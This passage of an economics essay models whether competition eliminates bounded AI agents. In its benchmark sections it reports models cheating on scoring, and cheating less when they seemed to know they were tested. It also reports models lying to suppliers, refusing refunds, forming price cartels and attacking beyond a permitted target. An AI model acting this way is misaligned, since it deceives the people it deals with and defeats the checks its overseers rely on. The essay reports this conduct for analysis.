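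A group can also lose its influence on prices long before it loses its money. *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, by Easley and Yang, models investors who feel losses more strongly than gains. After 100 years, these investors still have, on average, more than half of their initial share of wealth. But they stay out of the stock market, so other investors set stock prices from the start. Firms that deploy bounded agents could similarly keep much of their capital by retreating to quieter markets, while maximizing agents set prices in the rest.

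### When both kinds of firm persist

All these displacement times assume that the weaker firm stays weaker as its share falls. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, Zhang (2026) models a market with two types of trader, where each type's success depends on how common the other is. Disciplined traders have share x of the market, and the rest follow emotion or rules of thumb. The second group has bounded rationality rather than bounded goals, but the mathematics applies to any two types.

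Disciplined traders profit from other people's mistakes, so they do best when they are rare. Let b measure this benefit. The others benefit from disciplined traders, who keep prices close to fundamentals, and d measures that. The disciplined traders' advantage in growth is then

θ − (b + d)x

where θ is their advantage when they are very rare, after subtracting any extra costs they bear. If θ lies between zero and b + d, the advantage disappears at x = θ/(b + d). The market moves toward that mixture from any starting point where both types are present. In Zhang's numerical example θ is 0.6 and b + d is 1.6, so 37.5 percent of traders end up disciplined.

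The earlier example of deployers whose agents accept every order has the same form, with θ equal to 4 and b + d equal to 6, so these deployers end up with two-thirds of the capital. To eliminate the cautious deployers, they would have to cut their relative costs by at least another 2 points. If their relative costs rose by 4 points, for instance because of insurance, they would disappear.

The two shares approach this mixture slowly. Near the balance point, a deviation shrinks at the rate (b + d)x(1 − x), which here is 1.3 percent a year, so half of it remains after 52 years. A decade after such agents arrived, the shares would mostly reflect how many deployers had started with each kind.

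If b + d is negative, each type does better as it becomes more common. The balance point, where one exists, is a tipping point, and the type that starts with more than its balance-point share takes the whole market. Zhang suggests that AI traders using similar data and models could push a financial market into this state, because they would all react at once. Something similar might happen among deployers if insurers and customers built their procedures around whichever kind of agent was already common. The model is purely theoretical, and nobody knows the values of b and d for AI deployers, or even the sign of their sum.

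### How AI's gains shrink on the way to market

How much faster one deployer grows than another depends on profit, and a large difference between agents can lead to only a small one in what their deployers sell. The best evidence comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately.

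Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (bundles of saved changes) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects they worked on by 50 percent, and their software releases by 30 percent. New apps had become more common on four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen.

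Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks. People still have to review code and decide what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for their time. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, where zero means that neither can replace the other. If the two inputs have equal weight, doubling the AI's output at one stage raises that stage's output by 21 percent, and even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26 percent.

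The effect of limiting an agent therefore depends on what is limited. For a deployer whose AI output has already doubled, a limit that makes the agent produce 10 percent less reduces final output by about 1.3 percent. But a limit that takes up 10 percent of reviewers' time, for example by requiring them to approve routine steps, reduces final output by about 9 percent. A spending cap may therefore barely reduce output, while an approval rule that looks equally modest could leave the firm far enough behind its competitors for market selection to affect it.

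The study compares using AI with not using it, rather than comparing two kinds of agent. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where many deployers would use their agents. Bottlenecks can also move, and if agents become good enough to review each other's work, differences between agents will matter more to final output and an approval rule will be a greater disadvantage compared with the alternative.

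### Copying is faster than growth, but less accurate

If each month a tenth of the firms still using bounded agents copied their rivals and switched, the share of firms using them would fall from 50 percent to 5 percent in 22 months.

AI tools have spread about that fast. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. By the end of 2024, two and a half years after GitHub launched the first widely used coding assistant, programmers in the US were writing about a third of new software functions with AI. If the share was 1 percent at the launch, growth alone could have produced this rise only if AI users had outgrown non-users by about 156 points a year.

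The same analysis found that less experienced programmers used AI most, but only experienced ones became more productive. So a practice can spread fastest among people it does not make more productive. Useful practices can also spread slowly, even when nobody is hiding them. Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives Differences in Management?*, surveyed 32,000 US manufacturing plants and found that 40 percent of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. Some of those plants may have had good reasons to differ, but probably not all of them did.

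A deployer can learn more from a test than from watching its rivals. Suppose its current agent earns $10 per task on average, with a standard deviation of $10, and a maximizing agent would earn 20 cents more. If the deployer gives 20,000 tasks to each agent, the expected 20-cent difference is two standard errors above zero. At 1,000 tasks a day for each agent, the test takes 20 days, while a 2-point gap takes 400 years to show up in two firms' growth.

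Such a test often misses rare accidents. Suppose the maximizing agent also makes a $50,000 mistake once in every 100,000 tasks, which the bounded agent never makes. These mistakes cost an average of 50 cents per task, so the bounded agent is more profitable by 30 cents per task. But the 20,000 test tasks have an 82 percent chance of including no such mistake, so the deployer will probably conclude that it should switch to the maximizing agent. If its rivals run similar tests, most of them will make the same error. Imitation can therefore remove bounded agents within months even when they are more profitable, if their advantage lies in preventing rare losses.

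New technology can also change which firms are stronger before competition has removed the weaker ones. Demirer and colleagues studied three generations of tools, all released between 2022 and 2026, and the measured effects rose around major model launches. A limit on an AI agent that barely reduces a firm's profit with one model may reduce it substantially with the next, or the next model may be reliable enough that the limit no longer prevents any errors.

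Suppose a new model comes out every six months, and each release is equally likely to give bounded or maximizing agents a 20-point advantage in yearly growth. If the advantage always went to the same kind, the other's market share would fall to 5 percent in 15 years. With random changes, each kind would still have between 37 and 63 percent by then in about two cases out of three. A deployer that tests for three weeks and then switches can profit from an advantage that lasts six months, but one that waits to see which of its rivals grows faster can't, because it takes about four years to distinguish even a 20-point gap from luck.

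## What convex returns do to selection

In many of the earlier examples, selection took a century or more because small differences in quality led to small differences in profit. Where returns are convex, a slightly better agent can earn a firm much more profit, so a firm with a slightly worse agent may run out of money within a few years.

### How a 5 percent shortfall can cost most of the market

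Suppose that each firm's share of sales is proportional to the quality of its agent raised to a power k. With two firms of quality q₁ and q₂, the share of the first is

q₁ᵏ / (q₁ᵏ + q₂ᵏ)

Customers react more strongly to small differences in quality when k is higher. The table gives a bounded agent's market share against a maximizing rival of quality 1. The qualities 0.95 and 0.995 are the average scores of the 0.1-quantilizer and the 0.01-quantilizer from the earlier example. The profits are based on a hypothetical market worth $100 million a year, in which each firm has fixed costs of $40 million.

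| k | Share at quality 0.95 | Profit at quality 0.95 | Share at quality 0.995 | Profit at quality 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | $8.7 million | 50% | $9.9 million |
| 20 | 26% | −$13.6 million | 47% | $7.5 million |
| 50 | 7% | −$32.9 million | 44% | $3.8 million |

The firm with quality 0.95 loses money whenever k is above about 8. At a k of 20, reserves of $40 million would last it about three years. These losses threaten bounded agents much more than the 2-point growth gap in the earlier examples. Blume and Easley's corollaries are of little help here because they assume concave revenue.

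Convex returns hurt tightly limited agents far more than loosely limited ones. Even at k = 50, the 0.01-quantilizer makes a profit, but its multiple on expected hidden harm is 100, compared with 10 for the 0.1-quantilizer. Competition might therefore push deployers to loosen their agents' limits well before it pushed them to remove the limits.

An agent's market share also depends on how many of its actions customers judge. If they judge thousands, they see its average score, and the agent of quality 0.95 gets 7 percent of the market at a k of 50. If each contract depends on a single action, which may score anywhere from 0.90 to 1.00, the agent gets about 13 percent, because its best actions gain more sales than its worst ones lose.

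### Luck in a winner-take-all market

As k rises without limit, the firm with the better agent takes the whole market. But the better design doesn't always perform better in a given round. Suppose that each firm's quality also varies by luck, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the two firms then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, nearly three times the 0.05 gap between the designs, so the weaker design wins 36 percent of winner-take-all rounds.

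That is more than the 26 percent it gets when k is 20 and there is no luck. On average, the two designs divide sales in a winner-take-all market with this much luck as they would in a luck-free market with a k of about 11. Luck therefore limits how strongly a firm's expected sales can depend on its design, however large the prize.

The result depends heavily on the amount of luck. When luck has a standard deviation of 0.02, the weaker design wins only 4 percent of rounds. More rivals also hurt it, because winning against a large field takes exceptional luck. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it wins 57 percent as often as a single better rival does, but only about 40 percent as often as each of nine better rivals.

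If the firms repeat the contest every year with fresh luck, the better design gradually pulls ahead. The weaker one has a 17 percent chance of winning most of 11 rounds and a 0.2 percent chance of winning most of 101. A firm using the weaker design may not survive that long, since a firm earns nothing in a year it loses. The chance of losing all of the next five rounds is 11 percent with the weaker design and 0.6 percent with the better one, so a firm with the weaker design needs larger reserves.

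### When the first winner's lead compounds

Suppose instead that each win improves the winner's agent, for instance because the firm learns from its new customers. If a win adds 0.05 to quality in all later rounds, a weaker design that wins the first round then matches its rival. If it loses, the gap doubles, and its chance of winning the next round drops to 24 percent. Eventually, one firm gets so far ahead that luck can no longer help the other catch up.

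The weaker design wins permanently 22 percent of the time. If each win adds only 0.01, that chance falls to about 4.5 percent, because the better design's advantage has more rounds to take effect. If each win adds enough for the first round to decide the permanent winner, the chance is 36 percent. Faster compounding therefore speeds up selection but makes the weaker design more likely to win.

W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an early version of a well-known 1989 article, explains how chance can determine the winner in such markets. It models two technologies that each become more valuable as more people adopt them. Half of the adopters naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other. They arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it.

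To apply the model to agents, suppose each adoption adds $1,000 to the yearly value of that kind of agent. At the start, cautious deployers would gain $4,500 more from a bounded agent, and other deployers would gain $9,500 more from a maximizing one.

1. While neither kind is far ahead, each deployer follows its own preference, and the lead moves up and down like a running count of coin tosses.
2. If maximizing agents get 5 adopters ahead, cautious deployers start choosing them too, and every later deployer does the same.
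3. If bounded agents get 10 adopters ahead, every later deployer chooses those.

Bounded agents win the market one time in three, and when they do, the average deployer is $2,500 a year worse off than if everyone used maximizing agents. On average, only 50 deployers have chosen by the time the outcome is settled, which Arthur calls lock-in. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could work out the odds but couldn't predict the winner without knowing the order in which deployers arrived.

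Lock-in can also work against bounded agents, even without luck. Suppose all deployers are alike. Maximizing agents are worth $10,000 at first and gain $100 with each adoption, while bounded agents are worth $8,000 and gain $200. The first deployer picks a maximizing agent because it is worth more at the time, and every later deployer does the same. After 100 adoptions, maximizing agents are worth $20,000, but bounded agents would have been worth $28,000 after the same number. Since no one has adopted bounded agents, they are still worth only $8,000 to the next deployer, and a subsidy of less than $12,000 would not change its choice.

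One of Arthur's historical examples is the gasoline car, which he argues gained its decisive lead over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were temporarily better. He also cites evidence that a fully developed steam engine might have been preferable. Such claims are hard to check, because nobody developed the losing technology to the same degree. A more skeptical account on FindLaw reserves the term lock-in for cases where a better alternative exists, people know about it and switching would not cost much. Few historical cases are likely to meet all three conditions.

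Arthur's assumptions only partly fit AI agents. He assumes that adopters never switch and that nobody owns the technologies, but a deployer may be able to replace its agent in an afternoon, and an AI company can cut its price to win early customers. He also notes that both technologies can survive if the benefits of further adoption run out. Lock-in is probably most likely where staff training, records and other software come to depend on one kind of agent.

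Differences among users can also keep one technology from taking over a market. Arthur reports that two cotton-spinning machines shared the market until the 1920s. One was more efficient but needed particular grades of cotton, while the other could handle a wider range, so the better choice depended on which cotton a manufacturer could get. Bounded agents could similarly survive among deployers for whom mistakes are unusually expensive.

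### Increasing returns in the share equation

In *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, Metcalfe (1994) distinguished several kinds of increasing returns and showed how they affect selection. The simplest way to include them in the share equation is to let a firm's profit rate depend on its share.

Suppose one of two firms has a profit rate 2 points lower than its rival's when they are the same size, and every 10 points of market share add 1 point to a firm's profit rate. If they start with equal shares, the rival's advantage grows from 2 points to 11 as it gains share, and the weaker firm's share falls to 5 percent in about 47 years. This would take about 147 years if market share did not affect profit rates. But if the weaker firm starts with 70 percent of the market, its size gives it a 4-point advantage, which outweighs its 2-point disadvantage,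 and it takes the whole market.

The weaker firm takes over the market if its starting share is above 60 percent. Increasing returns therefore speed up selection but can also reverse its direction, depending on which kind of agent was common when the competition began. If size instead reduced profit rates by the same amount, the weaker firm would settle at 40 percent of the market from any starting share. This fits the standard result, reproduced in Mazzucato's *A Computational Model of Economies of Scale and Market Share Instability*, that decreasing returns lead to a single equilibrium and increasing returns to several.

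Convex returns to quality can make selection fast without giving larger firms any advantage. The models that Fontanelli surveys multiply the effect of any difference in quality by a number, the strength of selection. He suggests this strength is low when customers have trouble comparing products or switching between them. With a strength of 20, a firm of quality 0.95 that starts with half the market falls to 24 percent after one period, 6 percent after two and 0.3 percent after three. In the earlier formula with a k of 20, the same firm stays at 26 percent, because last period's sales don't affect what customers choose in the next.

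A larger firm can also attract more customers without being better. Fontanelli describes models in which each new customer picks a firm with a probability equal to its market share. If two identical firms start with one customer each, every final division of the market is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of them ends up with more than 90 percent.

Models like these don't always end in monopoly. *International trade and technological competition in markets with dynamic increasing returns* finds that one firm takes over if every firm's productivity is fixed, but not if firms learn and new ones enter. So a lead that would be permanent in Arthur's model may last only until a rival finds something better.

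### When only a few firms compete

Luck mostly averages out across a hundred deployers of each kind, but not across the few firms that convex returns tend to leave in a market. Suppose a bounded design and a maximizing design compete in several separate markets, each with one winner and the same amount of luck as before. The weaker design has only a 0.2 percent chance of winning most of the markets if there are 101 of them, but a 30 percent chance if there are three. The argument that selection favors the better design is about averages over many outcomes, and a market that ends up with a single developer produces only one.

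A small number of firms also weakens the link between profit and survival. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer (1989) showed that profit maximizers are not always the most likely to survive when firms have market power, meaning that their decisions affect prices or their rivals' profits. A firm can be what Schaffer calls "spiteful", giving up some profit in a way that lowers its rivals' profits even more. It is then more likely to fail than if it had maximized profit, but less likely to fail than its rivals.

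Suppose two firms each earn $10 million a year and need $5 million of it to pay their lenders. One cuts its prices, which reduces its own profit to $7 million and its rival's to $3 million. The rival can't pay its lenders and eventually fails. In a market of a hundred firms, the same price cut would still cost the firm $3 million, but the $7 million loss would be spread over 99 rivals. Each would lose about $71,000, which is too little to make any of them fail.

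Schaffer's result counts against the market selection hypothesis, but it doesn't favor bounded agents in general, because the firm that gains is more aggressive than a profit maximizer. An agent whose limits prevent it from starting or answering a price war could be especially vulnerable to such a firm. A deployer of bounded agents could also sacrifice profit to hurt its rivals more, for example by persuading regulators to require human approval of large payments. If the rule cost it $1 per task for extra paperwork and cost its rivals $5 because they had to hire approvers, it would gain on them despite earning less.

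### Developers and deployers

Whether convex returns threaten bounded agents depends on whose returns are convex. AI developers compete in one large market, while the firms that deploy their models sell insurance, software, legal advice and much else in separate markets, each with its own value of k.

Revenue is highly concentrated among AI developers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research organization Epoch AI, puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in August at about $105 billion a year, a run rate that extends recent revenue to a full year. It also cites an estimate that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion, so the two companies had more than half of it.

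OpenAI's lead did not last. According to You and Bye's figures, Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue rose from about 30 percent at the start of 2026 to about 62 percent by August. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic's quarterly sales passed OpenAI's in the second quarter.

Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reported that Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion by November, citing a company filing that also warned of slower growth. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, put OpenAI's at about $70 billion, which would bring Anthropic's share of the combined total back down to about 54 percent. The figures come from different sources and may not be strictly comparable, but swings of this size are much faster than any in the manufacturing studies.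 They also suggest that no developer has yet locked in an early lead.

None of this shows how steep the developers' market is, because Parekh gives the two companies' models the same score, and two agents of equal quality get equal shares at any value of k. Concentration could also come from the cost of developing an AI model. In a standard economic model that Fontanelli describes, the market supports fewer firms when fixed costs are higher, even if customers barely react to small differences in quality.

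The revenue figures cover sales by developers, so they don't show how steep the deployers' markets are. The closest evidence comes from ordinary firms. Dosi and colleagues estimate that a firm that became 10 percent more productive gained about 2 percent in sales. If a deployer's sales responded to its agent's quality in the same way, k would be about 0.2, and a deployer with an agent of quality 0.95 would lose 1 percent of its sales. Productivity in manufacturing is a rough substitute for the quality of an agent, but 0.2 is far below 20 or 50.

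An agent is also only one part of what most deployers sell. Suppose the agent accounts for a fifth of a product's quality and the rest is the same for two competing firms. A 5 percent shortfall in one firm's agent becomes a 1 percent shortfall in its product. Even at a k of 50, the firm with the weaker agent keeps 38 percent of a two-firm market, compared with 7 percent if the agent were the whole product.

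Some deployers face steep returns. If two firms' agents bid for the same contract, the lower bid may win all of it, and in some kinds of trading the fastest order takes the whole profit. The agent's performance is also most of what these firms offer, so limits on that performance could be very expensive. A law firm whose agent drafts contracts for longstanding clients is much safer.

Deployers' markets also depend on the developers that supply them. Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2016), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, modeled firms that depend on long-term suppliers and found that a weak firm can grow because its partners are strong. Customers in the model respond to the total cost of the finished product, which includes each supplier's cost and a markup of 10 percent.

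Suppose one deployer of a bounded agent spends $70 per task, partly on people who approve the agent's payments, and another $22 to rent a model that costs its developer $20 to run. Its total cost is $92. A rival spends only $60 but pays another $44 to rent a model that costs $40 to run, for a total of $104. The first deployer gains customers even though its costs other than the model are higher. It keeps this advantage only as long as the rival stays with its developer. If the rival switches to the cheaper model, its total falls to $82.

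Where the limits are therefore matters as much as how tight they are. If a developer builds limits into its model and they slightly reduce its quality, the developer may lose a large part of its revenue to competitors. If it removes the limits for that reason, all its deployers get a less limited model at once. A deployer can still add its own budget or approval rule, and the cost of that rule affects its profit in its own market, where returns may be much less steep.

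## Whether bounding an agent lowers its deployer's profit

Convex returns magnify any gap in quality between two agents, and the examples so far have mostly assumed that the bounded agent is worse. Its limits may lose sales or take up people's time, but they may also prevent expensive mistakes or make customers more willing to buy. The net effect on profit could therefore be positive or negative.

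### The case that limits cost money

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that act will outcompete "tool AIs", which only give advice for people to carry out. The argument draws on the time that human approval takes. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the steps that are not sped up limit how fast the whole process can become. If a person causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, better software can at most double the program's speed.

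Requiring approval puts a firm at a greater disadvantage in output as agents get faster. If an agent spends 50 minutes on a job and a reviewer spends 10, a rival with no reviewer finishes in 50 minutes instead of 60 and completes 1.2 times as many jobs. If a new model cuts the agent's part to 5 minutes and review still takes 10, the rival finishes in 5 minutes instead of 15 and completes three times as many.

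This arithmetic applies to jobs that a firm must do one after another. An insurer can run agents on thousands of claims at once, so a ten-minute wait for review costs it little beyond the reviewer's wage. At $30 an hour, the review costs $5 per claim, which is most of the profit if the insurer makes $6 on each claim but only 1% if it makes $500. In fast trading, a late order may be worthless, but a firm can still cap the size of its program's orders, since software can enforce the cap with almost no delay.

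Gwern adds that human reviewers may eventually do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting their human opponents' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Office work has probably not reached that point. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

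A ceiling on an agent's goal costs money only when the agent could have exceeded it. Suppose a sales agent stops once it has earned $10,000 in a month. The ceiling costs nothing in a slow month, when only $8,000 is available, but it costs $4,000 in a good month, when $14,000 is available. If the two kinds of month are equally common, the agent averages $9,000, which is 18 percent less than a maximizer's $11,000. The deployer could raise the ceiling in good months, but only if it noticed them in time.

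Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run. An agent can always behave like a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This is a reasonable argument against systems that can't act at all, but many bounded agents can act. An agent with a spending cap, for example, can still run experiments within its budget.

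Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, claims more broadly that military and economic pressures will lead designers to build approximately rational systems, and expects these systems to protect themselves and acquire resources unless people design them very carefully. But an agent that fills a warehouse as cheaply as possible and then stops is perfectly rational, so pressure toward rationality need not work against limited goals.

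### When the objective contains an error

These costs assume that a higher score means more money for the deployer. In the earlier example, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, a maximizer got 100 and a 0.1-quantilizer, which draws from the top tenth, averaged 95. Suppose that actions scoring above 99 exploit an error in the objective and really yield −200. For instance, an agent that earns points for closing complaints might discover that the fastest way to close them is to delete them.

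The maximizer always picks one of these actions, so it gets −200. The 0.1-quantilizer picks one of them a tenth of the time, and its other choices average 94.5. Its overall average is

0.9 × 94.5 − 0.1 × 200 ≈ 65

Stronger optimization does much worse here. A 0.01-quantilizer, which draws from the top hundredth of actions, also gets −200, because all of those actions exploit the error. Drawing from roughly the top quarter works best, averaging about 75, while plain imitation averages 47.

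A deployer usually doesn't know whether its objective contains such an error. If the probability of one is p, the maximizer's expected result is 100 − 300p and the 0.1-quantilizer's is about 95 − 30p. The quantilizer is therefore more profitable in expectation if p is above about 1.9 percent.

That threshold assumes nobody corrects the error. If the deployer notices the first bad result and fixes the objective, the maximizer earns 300 less than normal on the first task and 100 on each task after it. The quantilizer takes ten tasks on average to hit the same error, but then loses almost as much. After that, the maximizer earns 5 more per task than the quantilizer.

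The quantilizer does better if errors stay hidden or new ones appear often enough. If a new error replaces the old one every 10 tasks, and the deployer fixes each error once its agent runs into it, the quantilizer averages about 75 and the maximizer 70. If a new error appears only every 20 tasks, the maximizer averages 85 and the quantilizer 82. A quantilizer's deployer also has more time to build reserves before the first big loss, which helps if that loss could bankrupt it.

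Current models do exploit errors in scoring. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests of Anthropic's models on tasks that deliberately offer a way to cheat. On one task, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of attempts and Fable 5.2 in 34 percent. When the prompt also mentioned the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, Fable 5.2's rate fell to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed. The author calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a deployer that tests an agent before using it may greatly underestimate how often it will cheat.

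### Goals that change what rivals do

A firm can sometimes earn more by using an agent that does not maximize profit, because the agent's goal changes how a rival behaves. Economists call this strategic delegation. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price equal to 12 minus their total output. If both maximize profit, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

1. One firm hands its output decision to an agent whose goal is profit plus a bonus of 3 for each unit sold.
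2. The rival sees that this agent will produce a lot, so it cuts its own output to avoid flooding the market.
3. The agent makes 6 units and the rival makes 3, which puts the price at 3.
4. The firm with the agent earns 18, and its rival earns 9.

This works only if the rival knows the agent's goal and believes it won't change. If the rival expects an ordinary competitor and makes 4 units, the price falls to 2 and the firm with the agent earns only 12. A deployer that can quickly rewrite its agent's instructions may have trouble convincing the rival that it won't. If both firms adopt the same bonus, each makes 5 units and earns 10, less than if neither had adopted it.

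The example favors agents that are more aggressive than a profit maximizer. If an agent were limited to 3 units, the rival would expand from 4 units to 4.5, and the agent's deployer would earn 13.5 instead of 16. If the rival stayed at 4 units, the deployer would still earn 15.

A firm can earn more by using a less aggressive agent when firms compete on price and their products differ. Suppose each firm's sales equal 12 minus its own price plus 0.8 times its rival's price, again with no costs. Two profit maximizers each charge 10 and earn 100. If one of them uses an agent that can't charge less than 12, the other does best by raising its price to 10.8. The firm with the price floor then earns about 104, and its rival earns about 117.

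So the limit increases its deployer's profit, but it increases the rival's profit more. If both firms started with equal capital and reinvested all their profits, the deployer would grow faster than it would without the limit, but under the share equation its market share would still shrink toward zero.

### Agents running a simulated business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has measured how much different models earn and how honestly they behave. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs instructs the model to maximize its profits and bank balance, and tells it that only its final balance counts.

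Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results from September. The table shows each model's average balance across runs in which it operated alone. Some of the conduct comes from the arena version, in which several models run competing machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
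| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Dishonesty was sometimes profitable. In one run, Opus 5.5 was buying sodas for $1.35 each but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. Yet Astra, the model with the highest balance, never lied. It led GPT-6 Sol by $1,087, about the same as the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra's average. A simulated year also cost $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, and subtracting those fees would cut the lead to $381. It is therefore unclear whether honesty raised or lowered Astra's profit.

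Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but this doesn't explain its lower balance, because the balances come from solo runs, in which there were no competitors to collude with. The $1,947 difference between the two Opus models is also smaller than the $2,094 margin on Opus 5's average.

An earlier comparison has similar problems. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 no longer used most of its predecessors' deceptive practices but earned less. At its highest effort setting, the model produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its memory more than twice as often. Anthropic separately found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust in several agentic settings, such as in resisting malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. These weaknesses, rather than its better behavior, may explain its lower earnings.

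Solo earnings may also be a poor predictor of results in direct competition. On the solo leaderboard, Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by $10,937 to $7,524. But Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won when the two competed directly, and that it used honest tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The report relies on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5.

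Many of these agents tried to agree on higher prices. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. An agent unable to break its own price floor would have made a more credible offer, but its rivals could still have undercut it.

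The clearest example of caution costing money comes from a Chinese report published in November 2026, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*. According to the report, Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth at running a vending machine for a year. The model suspected that it was being tested and treated a supplier's closure as a trap. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts.

Nobody had limited Fable 5.2's orders, but a deployer that capped its agent's spending could lose money in the same way. If an item sells for $2 and costs 80 cents in bulk or $1 in small orders, buying in small orders cuts the profit on each item by 17 percent. A spending cap can therefore raise the deployer's costs even if it barely affects how much the agent gets done.

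Vending-Bench compares different models that all had instructions to maximize, so it can't separate the effect of limits from the effect of ability. A better test would run the same model with and without a limit. It would also have to count later consequences, because the final balance doesn't include the cost of a lawsuit that comes after the year ends.

Results with real money are much less impressive. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own businesses and run them. In early December 2026, the 15 businesses on display had made 12 sales between them, and all were losing money, for a combined loss of $2,742. A business with no sales had the smallest loss, $18, and one with two sales had the largest, $503. Closing each business when its loss reached $100 would have cut the combined loss to at most $1,288. But new businesses often lose money at first, so such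 a rule could close one that would have succeeded.

### How much autonomy users grant

If approving an agent's actions wasted more time than it saved, people would presumably stop doing it as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions, including sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so over 40 percent of the time.

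However, experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have replaced approval in advance with monitoring, which takes less of their time and still lets them stop a mistake. This suggests that approval is burdensome but some supervision is worth keeping. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people who were less willing to trust the agent may have quit long before their 750th session. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections.

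Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on its models. About 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8 percent of the actions seemed irreversible. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones, perhaps because people do not want to approve hundreds of steps.

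These estimates are probably too high, because the Claude model used for classification sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. They also cover only one developer's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can easily test an agent's work. In law or medicine, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it, so users may be slower to let agents act without approval.

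The study did not measure profit. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but better models could explain both changes. At most, the data show that limits on agents were still common in early 2026, when agents were too new for competition to have removed much.

### Who pays for accidents

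Even a limit that prevents a great deal of harm may not be profitable, because the deployer may not have to pay for the harm. Let c be the yearly cost of a limit and d the amount by which it reduces the yearly chance of an accident. The limit pays for itself if

c < d × (L + F + T)

Here L is the compensation the deployer would owe after an accident, F is any fine, and T is the profit it would lose as customers left.

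Suppose a limit on an agent costs $1 million a year and lowers the annual chance of an accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The limit raises the deployer's profit only if an accident would cost the deployer more than $50 million. If an accident would do $100 million of harm, and the deployer would pay $30 million in compensation and lose another $5 million in business, the limit saves the deployer an average of $700,000 a year, which is less than it costs. It is still worth having for society, because it prevents an average of $2 million a year in harm.

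Bankruptcy makes this problem worse. A deployer worth $10 million can't lose more than that, however much harm its agent does, so the same limit saves it at most $200,000 a year. Large firms therefore have more reason to limit their agents than small ones.

Customers can provide some of the missing incentive if they can tell which agents are safer. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertised a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks. Astra never went beyond the target it had permission to attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time. OpenAI evidently expects buyers to care about this, though the announcement doesn't show how much more they would pay. Astra's Vending-Bench balance suggests that such restraint is at least compatible with high earnings.

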